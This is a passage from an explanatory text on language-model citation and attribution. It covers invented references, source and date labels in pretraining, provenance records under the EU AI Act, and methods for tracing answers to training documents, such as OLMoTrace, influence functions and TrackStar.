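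Their estimate probably also misses many chimeric references, because they checked only titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the right conference but four wrong authors. A title search would accept it. Zhao and colleagues expect such cases to be relatively few, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models produce many of them, at least from memory. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, therefore count a reference as hallucinated if its author list is substantially wrong, even when the work exists. But comparing authors can fail when an altered title no longer leads to the real paper, which is the main reason it flagged only two of the nine chimeric references in İlter's check.

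Zhao and colleagues found that author names in invented references were 22 percent less likely than those in real references to match a known researcher. When a name did match, that researcher had on average 69 percent more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Prominent names may displace less common ones here, much as Kaplan's did in DeepSeek's answer, but the audit did not test for overshadowing.

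Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85 percent of the invented references were still there.

An invented reference can become training data once it is published. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an earlier preprint that contained the same error until its authors corrected it, and suspects that a model learned it there. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of nonexistent works have entries on Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A model trained on those papers could repeat such a reference exactly as it appeared in the corpus.

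## Labelling training text with its source and date

The training loss rewards a model for predicting text, regardless of who wrote it. Developers can add an incentive to track sources by including a document identifier, web address or date in the training text as extra tokens.

The position of the label determines what the model learns. A label before a document teaches the model what text to expect from a source, p(text | label). If the label comes after the document and counts towards the loss, the model learns which source to expect for a text, p(label | text). A model needs the second ability to name its sources, so putting a newspaper's name at the top of a page does not teach it to cite the newspaper.

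### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Khalifa and colleagues call their method source-aware training. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a finished model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100,000 documents that contained identifiers. They then used instruction tuning (training on example requests and replies) to teach the model to end each answer with the identifier of a supporting document.

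Each document mixed facts about two to four invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Its identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The example questions covered only half of the documents. The researchers tested the model on the other half, which it had been trained on but not trained to cite.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model failed to cite the right documents in this test. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had linked the identifier to the whole document, while each question asked about a single fact. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3 percent of those, so it got both right about 42 percent of the time. A model trained without identifiers answered 80.9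 percent correctly, so the labels did not reduce accuracy here.

Repeating the identifiers also made the training text about 80 percent longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Another arrangement put the identifier only once, at the end of the document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the identifier. This did less damage but made every answer longer.

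The model also had to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Copying a fact into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. Documents with many facts were harder to cite than documents with few.

Every fact in this corpus appears in exactly one document, so the document that supports an answer is also the one the model learned it from. Corroborative and contributive attribution therefore identify the same document. Few real corpora have each fact in only one document.

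### Restating facts together with their titles

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real documents. Their corpus of 390 million tokens combined Wikipedia articles, web pages from Common Crawl and scientific papers with invented documents from the RepliQA collection, which the models had not seen before. Each document's title served as its identifier, and a language model wrote titles for web pages that lacked usable ones. The main experiments continued the pretraining of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights.

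The simplest method, passive indexing, appends the title to each piece of a document. Active indexing adds synthetic text that another language model writes from the documents, and it works in both directions:

- From source to fact, the added text consists of questions that name a title, with answers drawn from that document. An example would be "According to 'Mayors of Eastmere', who took office in 2023?"
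- From fact to source, software collects related passages from three to five documents. The language model then writes a task that requires all of them and an answer that cites a title for each statement.

These additions totalled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original corpus. The table shows citation precision, which is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. For the papers and invented documents, it is the share that match the one reference document. The first three columns of figures are for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

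| Documents behind the questions | Instruction tuning only | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | – |

Citation recall, the share of statements with the support they need, was similar, at 26 to 34 percent with active indexing. The model also learned more facts with the synthetic text, correctly answering 31.9 percent of the questions on the invented documents, compared with 24.8 percent after passive indexing.

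Wikipedia is the easiest source to cite because its titles usually name the subject, so a model can guess them. GPT-4.1 gave correct answers on Wikipedia about twice as often as the Qwen model but could not cite the web pages or papers at all. However, the comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because it had no training on this set of titles, some of which a language model had made up. It also had to write the titles freely, while the software restricted the Qwen models to titles that existed.

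Repetition alone taught the model to match documents to their titles, but not to identify the sources of its own answers. With more passes over the invented documents, the passively indexed model's accuracy at naming a document's title from its full text rose from 27.0 to 74.6 percent. But when it had only a question and its own answer, its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent. The actively indexed model reached 95.2 percent with the full text and 54.2 percent with only the question and its own answer.

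Larger models cited sources more accurately. On scientific papers, active indexing gave a precision of 20.0 percent with 3 billion weights and 32.6 percent with 7 billion, and the trend continued in further tests with up to 14 billion weights. Adding more synthetic text also improved citation, up to the largest amount tested, 16 times the original corpus.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model was just picking the title closest in meaning to the question. In a version trained only on the invented documents, the right title was on average the 208th closest of 6,822. Precision was 55.9 percent where the title helped most and still 40.0 percent where it helped least, so the model had learned real links between facts and documents.

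Overall precision in that version was 46.7 percent, almost twice the figure for the same kind of documents in the mixed corpus. The amount of synthetic text may have differed too, but having fewer documents to tell apart probably helped. If so, citing sources correctly would be much harder with a corpus of billions of pages.

Restricting the output to existing titles stops the model from inventing identifiers, but it can still cite the wrong document. At a precision of 24.4 percent, about three in four citations name a document other than the reference, although a few of those may still support the answer.

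The synthetic text can introduce its own errors. The researchers discarded the roughly 5 percent of generated examples that cited invalid titles. A false statement attached to a valid title would pass that filter, and the model would then learn to attribute it to a real document.

### Internal and retrieved citations together

Active indexing takes a lot of computation once, but adds none to each question afterwards. Huang and colleagues estimate that a system that retrieves documents has to process about 130 times as many input tokens per question. But a retrieval system can cite a page published this morning, whereas an indexed model would need more training first.

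The researchers compared the two approaches using searches of varying quality, from keyword matching to a stronger method that compares meanings. The model's internal citations were better than citations to retrieved documents when the search was poor, but worse when it was good. Combining the two approaches generally worked best. One combined system answered from the retrieved documents if the model rated them sufficient, and otherwise also used the model's memory. Always choosing the better of the internal and retrieved answers would have improved results further, so the combined systems did not always pick the right one.

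A correct internal citation also does not prove that the model learned the fact from that document. Qwen2.5 had very probably been trained on Wikipedia before the experiment, so it could have learned the answer then and the title during the experiment. The test for Wikipedia and web pages checks only whether the cited document supports the statement (corroborative attribution). The test on invented documents comes closer to showing where the model learned the fact (contributive attribution), because the model could hardly have learned their contents anywhere else.

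### Facts with many sources

Common facts pose a different problem. Suppose each of the 400 pages that name Ada Brandt as mayor of Eastmere ended with its own identifier. Given the statement about Brandt, a model that matched the corpus's counts would assign each identifier a probability of 1/400, so it would choose its citation almost at random. Labelling pages by publisher would help. If the Eastmere Gazette had published 100 of the pages, the model would assign its name a probability of 1/4. But a newspaper's name is a much less useful citation than a particular article, and without a date it makes an outdated answer seem somewhat more reliable.

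Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources that developers know to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would reduce the cost and the number of competing identifiers, but the model could not cite a source for facts it learned elsewhere.

Few systems use this kind of citation. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found attribution from a model's own weights in question answering and a few writing tasks, but not in fact checking or summarisation. Nobody has yet shown that this method works in models as large as those behind leading chatbots.

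### Web addresses before the text

A larger body of work puts the label before the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), each document begins with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, to help the model learn better. The training loss excludes the label, so the model never learns to produce it and cannot use it to cite. The researchers removed the labels for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without them.

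A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ordinary training reached 55.7 percent on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. With one training run per method and 1,000 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

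When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average was again 56.7 percent. The labels evidently helped by showing which documents came from the same site, and did not need to indicate whether that site was an encyclopedia or a joke forum.

Real site names let a user steer the finished model. It answered 60.9 percent of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia website came before them, compared with 53.6 percent for the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had therefore learned to write differently for different sites, but this doesn't show that it can identify which site a given fact came from.

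Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain with the same recipe, perhaps because their data and tests were different. They did see a gain when they used full URLs and mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, this variant matched ordinary training on 100 billion. The improvement appeared when the prompt included five worked examples, with the average score rising from 46.7 to 47.8 percent. Without examples, the average rose only to 46.9 percent. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training.

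A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality labels do help if they are detailed enough. A score with dozens of levels worked about as well as a web address, while one with three levels made no difference. Using the address and the detailed score together had no lasting benefit over ordinary training.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the effect of prompt length. They trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five labels, when all present, identified the grammar behind a string. The models then had to continue new strings without any labels. The table shows how often the completed strings were grammatical.

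| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When a label identifies the grammar during training, a model has less need to learn to infer it from the first few symbols. Without the label, the model then needs a longer prompt to infer the grammar. Questions to a chatbot are often short, so training with labels could make its answers worse, although artificial grammars are far from real language and post-training might fix the problem.

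These experiments measured general ability, not whether labelled models invent fewer facts, give fewer outdated answers or avoid confusing two towns called Eastmere. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle unreliable sources, suggests labelled pretraining as a possible remedy, arguing that ordinary models can distinguish sources mainly by superficial differences in style.

### Dates and time slices

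Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested date labels more directly in *Specialists Learn Faster*. They generated records of 25,000 invented people for every year from 2000 to 2024. Some facts, such as a birthday, never changed, while others, such as an employer, changed often. In one version of the corpus, each record began with its year, as in "In 2010". They trained small models, with 110 to 682 million weights, on the records in either random or chronological order.

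When trained on the records in shuffled order, the models learned to use the year and answered well about every period. When trained on them in chronological order, the models did well on the most recent records but forgot earlier ones, even though every record had a date.

The loss explains the difference. The value of a date label is the amount by which it can reduce the loss:

benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year

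For Eastmere, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.30 without dates and zero with them, because each year has only one mayor. In a shuffled corpus, a model can therefore reduce its loss by about 0.30 by learning to use the year. If it is trained on the pages in date order, however, a long run of pages from 2018 and 2019 all name Brandt. During that run, the year doesn't help predict the mayor, so training does not push the model to use it.

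Chronological training had one advantage, which was that replacing an old fact with a new one took 27 to 58 percent fewer training steps than in the models trained on shuffled records. A developer may thus have to choose between a model that retains who held an office in each year and one that needs less training to update. Zhao and Zhu also describe a way to arrange the data that aims for both, by preserving facts that rarely change while keeping current ones easy to replace.

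*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses dates to divide the corpus instead of labelling it. The researchers trained six separate models, each on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about year t, the system combines only the models whose period is not later than t:

P(next token) = Σ w_k × P_k(next token), over all periods k up to t

The weights w_k add up to 1 and determine how much each model contributes. Text collected in 2020 cannot affect the answer to a question about 2016, and developers can add a model for a new period without changing the older models.

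On about 10,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the year, the best versions of the combined system were about 3 percent more accurate than ordinary models several times the size of each component. They also chose answers from the future up to 15 percent less often. But on general tests the combined system averaged 49.6 percent, while a single model trained on all the text averaged 52.5 percent. Each component is trained on only part of the corpus, so it learns less about things that do not change.

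This system dates each page by the day a crawler collected it, and new crawls contain many old pages. The method therefore keeps newer facts out of older models, but newer models can still learn old facts. With the Eastmere corpus, for example, the model for 2023 and 2024 could still learn mostly about Brandt.

Wrong dates can be worse than missing ones. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the collection dates of two versions of a page in the prompt lowered the accuracy of five models by 38 to 51 percentage points. The study did not test labels in training data, but a model that learns to rely on dates would presumably learn from wrong ones too.

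### Records of where training data came from

Before training starts, developers need a record of each document's origin and date, the licence that permits its use, and how processing changed it. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that sources can change after collection and that their earlier versions may disappear. They also warn that text written by another model adds a second layer of unknown sources, because only that model's developer may know what it was trained on.

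Existing records are often incomplete. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70 percent of them, and many of the licences they did list were wrong.

Dates can be unreliable even in carefully documented collections. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918 with a public record of which institution digitised each document. For 98.6 percent of the 166,648 documents with a year in their identifier, the catalogue gave the same year, though both could contain the same mistake. The date field was unreliable for files that people outside the libraries had uploaded.

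The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size, among other things. For text from the web, companies must list the main domain names but not individual pages. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

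The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, December 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

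Such a summary can show that a company trained its model on a certain newspaper's website, but not whether a particular answer came from there. Even a perfect record of the Eastmere corpus, with the date, publisher and licence of all 501 pages, would not settle that. If a model gave Tomas Reil's birthday correctly, the record would show that one page contained the date, but the model might have guessed. If the model wrote that Reil's town had a harbour, the record would list the pages about both towns but not show which pages had influenced the sentence.

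A provenance record describes what went into training, but explaining an answer also requires evidence of how the model used that material. *NanoKnow* (2026), a benchmark that separates what a model learned in pretraining from what the prompt supplies, calls it an open question where in the pretraining data a model learned a given fact.

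## Tracing an answer back to training documents

Few models have learned to cite their training documents, so researchers usually have to trace a finished answer back to the corpus. They can search the corpus for the answer's wording, estimate how much each document affected the answer, or train a separate program to pick out the likely source.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest test that Worledge and colleagues describe is an exact match, in which a document counts as a source if it contains a passage of the answer word for word. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that applies this test to the Allen Institute's Olmo models. Given a finished answer, the tool highlights some of its passages and lists training documents that contain them. For the Olmo 2 chat model with 32 billion weights, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data,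 in 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training examples.

Reading every document for each answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index from *Infini-gram* (2024), a search engine for very large text collections. The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there, so all the places where "The mayor of Eastmere is" occurs are next to each other. A program can find them by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain them and repeating, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of this size. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for Olmo 2.

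To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the tool searches for all the text from that word to the end of the answer. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with the text, so the tool needs only one lookup per starting word.

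The tool discards matches that lie inside longer ones or run past the end of a sentence. It keeps about one of the remaining matches for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long passages with rare words. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more. It then ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on one server with 40 terabytes of disk space and no GPUs.

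In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated the top document relevant in 63 percent of cases. The other top documents shared a passage with the answer but were on a different or broader topic.

A match shows only that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. For example, one Olmo answer stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in the corpus. A user can open the document, which often comes with its original web address, and judge whether it is reliable. But the same words could appear in a joke or a list of common errors, and the model might have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently.

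Small changes in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

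### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if the corpus contained one more copy of a document, or one fewer, without training the model again. The method comes from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula, which for a document d is

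I(d) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L(d) is the loss on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L(d) each contain one number per weight, which describes how f or L(d) changes when that weight increases slightly. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the weights change. If changing a weight would quickly make other documents harder to predict, the loss curves sharply and one extra document can move that weight only slightly. Multiplying the document's push on the weights by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives how far they would move.

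Suppose a corpus has only two documents, one naming Ada Brandt as mayor of Eastmere and one naming Tomas Reil. The model has a single weight w and gives "Brandt" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). After training, w is 0 and p is 0.5. The quantities in the formula are then

- ∇f = 1 − p = 0.5 for the answer "Brandt"
- H = p(1 − p) = 0.25, so H⁻¹ = 4
- ∇L = −0.5 for the Brandt document and +0.5 for the Reil document

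The Brandt document has an influence of −0.5 × 4 × (−0.5) = 1, and the Reil document has an influence of −1. The predicted effect of adding a copy of a document is its influence divided by the number of documents, which is two, so a second Brandt document should raise the log-probability of "Brandt" by 0.5. But a model trained on all three documents would give "Brandt" a probability of two thirds, which raises its log-probability by only 0.29.

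The estimate is poor because one document makes up a large part of such a small corpus. With the 440 mayor pages from the earlier example, the formula predicts that another Brandt page would raise the log-probability by 0.000227, which matches the increase calculated from the exact counts to three digits.

A real model has a much larger Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two much smaller matrices. It was about as accurate as an older method that can take thousands of steps, and far faster. They applied it only to the processing blocks, not to the attention heads. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected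 Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out the attention heads lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 in a test on a model with fewer than 2 million weights.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates more narrowly, as how the finished model would change if it fitted one document better while staying close to its current weights and outputs. They did not test how well this matches a document's effect during real training.

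The other demanding step is computing a gradient for every document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) report in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining. They used a sample of 5 million documents and processed their questions together, so that they could use each document's gradient for every question.

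*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method that avoids sampling. TrackStar stores each document's gradient, compressed to 65,536 numbers, so a new question requires only one new gradient and a comparison with the stored ones. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because long, irrelevant documents would otherwise dominate the results. For a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 365 million passages, the stored gradients filled 87 terabytes.

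Newer methods try to reduce the computation further. *Influcoder* (2026) trains an encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, to reproduce gradient-based rankings. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses copies of a model saved during its original training.

### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues tested whether the documents that most influence a factual answer are the ones that state the fact. They used 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with each of two ordinary search methods, BM25 and Gecko (which compares meanings). A separate model judged whether any of the passages stated the fact. To measure influence, the researchers gave the trained model one more training step on each passage and recorded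 how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The search methods were better at finding text that stated the fact, but the text TrackStar found changed the model more. Poor searching does not explain this difference, because in a second test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already known to state each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

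However, the extra step came at the end of training. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect by then, so this test shows what would change the finished model and is weaker evidence of where the model first learned the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with very common facts.

Many of the influential passages seem to support a guess. For example, the model correctly answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia. For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40 percent of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent matched at least part of a name in it. The share that stated the fact grew with model size and training length.

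Ruis and colleagues obtained similar results with two Cohere models. For each model, they ranked a sample of 5 million documents for 40 factual questions and looked for the answer in the top 500. They found the answer to 55 percent of the questions for the model with 7 billion weights and 30 percent for the one with 35 billion. These figures are probably too low, because the larger model was asked more obscure questions and the sample may not have contained the answer to some of them.

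Word order matters too. Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage had almost no influence unless the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. The sentence "Tomas Reil became mayor of Eastmere" might therefore contribute little when a user asks who the mayor of Eastmere is, even though it states the fact and any search engine would find it.

### Removing documents and training again

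Researchers can check such estimates by removing the documents and retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small models trained on Wikipedia. They looked at 3,221 facts, each connecting two names, such as Paris and France, that appeared together in at least ten sentences. They trained one model on everything, then another without the sentences that mentioned both names from any fact the first model had learned. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was too common.

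Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, even though the second model missed 261 facts that the first had gotten right, or about 40 percent of the first model's correct answers. The second model made up for some of these losses by correctly answering questions the first had missed. The test offered a list of possible answers, so removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, made the model less likely to choose Warsaw when the right capital was Prague.

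The researchers applied influence functions to the 261 facts for which the removed sentences evidently mattered. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, only 19 percent of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each fact mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66 percent mentioned just one. Some of the rest contained only a phrase such as "capital of". Short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, probably because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name in a short text too much weight. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts. Both methods were much better at finding the sentences behind some grammatical patterns.

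In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of Olmo 2's original training. They chose facts the model had learned during each stretch and replaced the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact with unrelated ones. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what always giving the most common answer would achieve. The model stopped learning the facts only when they replaced every document that mentioned either part, which was 17 to 44 percent of the documents in the stretch.

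*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports the same problem with Persian text. After every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact was removed, the model still answered many questions correctly in Persian, including some that it got wrong in English. A model can evidently reproduce a fact even without the sentences that seem to state it, which makes it hard to identify all of the fact's sources.

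In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25, an ordinary word search, to find documents related to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, then replaced those documents. Accuracy on recently learned questions fell by 13 to 42 points, more than when they chose the documents with a method that compares meanings. Word search can therefore find documents that matter for learning. Single passages from BM25 had less effect than TrackStar's in the other study, but the two results are compatible because Nadkarni and colleagues replaced many documents at once and early in training.

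Retraining also has limits as a test. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated exactly the same training, which they attribute to the way the work is spread over many chips. They averaged several runs, while Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one per corpus. This variation would hide the effect of removing one page out of 400. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

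### Training a program to find the source

A third approach uses examples with known sources to train a program that ranks documents. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) created such examples by having three language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. The researchers then trained nine open chat models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on these articles and on altered versions of them. Some versions stated the same facts in other words. Others, called anti-documents, kept the subject and style of an article but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions.

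The input to each ranking method is a model's answer, usually with the question, and the output is a ranked list of documents. Li and colleagues compared two new methods with eleven forms of text search:

- ScoringModel is a small neural network that places answers and documents in a shared space, where a short distance means a likely source. It learned from answers to questions about 80 percent of the articles, with anti-documents as examples of wrong sources, and the test used the other 20 percent.
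- SteerFuse needs no such training. It averages the chat model's internal state while the model reads a document, checks whether that state points towards the words of the answer, and combines the result with text search.

The table shows how often one of the top ten documents was a valid source, averaged over the nine models. For text search, it uses the best-performing of the eleven forms for each model and type of question.

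| Type of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Some words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel did best on every type of question, but almost half of its lists contained no valid source. Most of SteerFuse's success comes from the text search inside it. Combining the two signals was only 2 points better on average than using the better one alone. The eleven forms of text search did not include BM25, which was the best at finding facts in Chang and colleagues' study, so the advantage over ordinary search may be smaller than it looks.

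The scoring also has a weakness, because it never accepts an anti-document as a source even though the models trained on these altered versions. If a model repeated a changed fact it had learned from an anti-document, a method that correctly identified that document would get no credit.

Once the program has processed the documents, tracing each new answer takes little computation. But it searched only a few thousand articles and their variants. A real corpus has billions of documents, and there are hardly any answers with known sources for the program to learn from. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, and do not claim that the document caused the answer.

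### Tracing invented, outdated and conflated answers

An invented answer may have no source in the training data. If a model makes up 14 June as Tomas Reil's birthday, OLMoTrace might highlight "Tomas Reil was born on" and, separately, "born on 14 June", but find no passage with both the name and the date. This suggests that the date may be invented, but OLMoTrace matches exact wording, so it would also miss a page that gave the same date in other words.

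Influence functions and learned rankers always rank some document first, whether or not it supports the answer. Every question in DataDignity has a source, so its scores do not measure whether a ranker could recognise an answer that has no source.

Influential documents can still help explain a wrong guess. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers from their largest model. For 28.5 percent, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the test expected "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page that repeatedly said an entry was only available in English and a few other languages.

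For an outdated answer such as "The mayor of Eastmere is Ada Brandt", OLMoTrace would find the sentence on 400 pages and show ten of them at random. It would not show Reil's pages, because they do not contain those words. The dates and addresses of the ten pages might reveal that they are old, but only if the user thought to check them.

In the simple influence model with one weight, a Brandt page has an influence of 0.1 on the answer "Brandt", while a Reil page has an influence of 10 on the answer "Reil". A Reil page also has an influence of −1 on "Brandt", so it lowers that answer's probability ten times as much as a Brandt page raises it. Listing the documents with the most negative influence on an answer might therefore reveal the newer fact. Influence functions already produce negative scores, but a real model is far more complicated, and the studies described here did not test this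 method on outdated facts.

When an answer conflates sources, each part needs its own trace. Worledge and colleagues make this possible by defining attribution for any span of an answer, marked by its first and last token. Suppose a model writes that Reil, mayor since 2023, will rebuild Eastmere's harbour. A trace of the whole sentence mixes documents about two different towns. Tracing the claims about the mayor and the harbour separately might lead to two sets of pages, and a reader could then notice that they describe different places.

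Shared names make the results of tracing tools harder to interpret. OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches into one highlight, so if one match ends with "Eastmere" and the next begins with it, a sentence assembled from two documents looks like one continuous match until the user opens the documents. Shared names also complicate influence function rankings, as the two men called Alemayehu show. A highly ranked page about the wrong Eastmere may have caused an error, or it may rank highly only because it shares the name.

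### Closed corpora

All these methods require the corpus. Influence functions also require the model's weights, though text matching can work without them. Nadkarni and colleagues used Olmo because they also needed the order of the training documents and copies of the model saved during training. Most developers keep their corpora secret, which Hohensinner and colleagues attribute to commercial interests.

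Developers can still trace answers internally. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose operator has the full training data. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's models because they had access to the company's data. But a public tracing tool would make it easier to find copyrighted or personal material in a corpus, which may give companies another reason not to offer one.

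Outsiders can search public collections instead. The indexes built for *Infini-gram* cover four of them, with 5 trillion tokens in total. Closed models were probably trained on much of the same web text, so a match suggests that a passage may have been in a model's training data but cannot confirm it. Researchers can also train an open model on their own documents, as Li and colleagues did. They can then reliably trace the new facts to their sources, but not what the model learned earlier.

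Outsiders without access to the corpus also cannot check a company's claims about where an answer came from. This could matter if influence functions are used to decide payments to authors and publishers, as researchers have proposed. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the errors they found could lead to unfair compensation or to blaming the wrong documents for a model's behaviour.

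## Retrieving documents and citing them

Answers are easier to trace to their sources with retrieval-augmented generation than by searching a training corpus, because the software uses only a handful of documents for each question and can keep a list of them. Li and colleagues describe an early example, OpenAI's WebGPT of 2021, which learned to browse the web with Bing and gather references for its answers.

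### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks in 2026 who the mayor of Eastmere is, and a retrieval system holds the same 501 pages as the training corpus.

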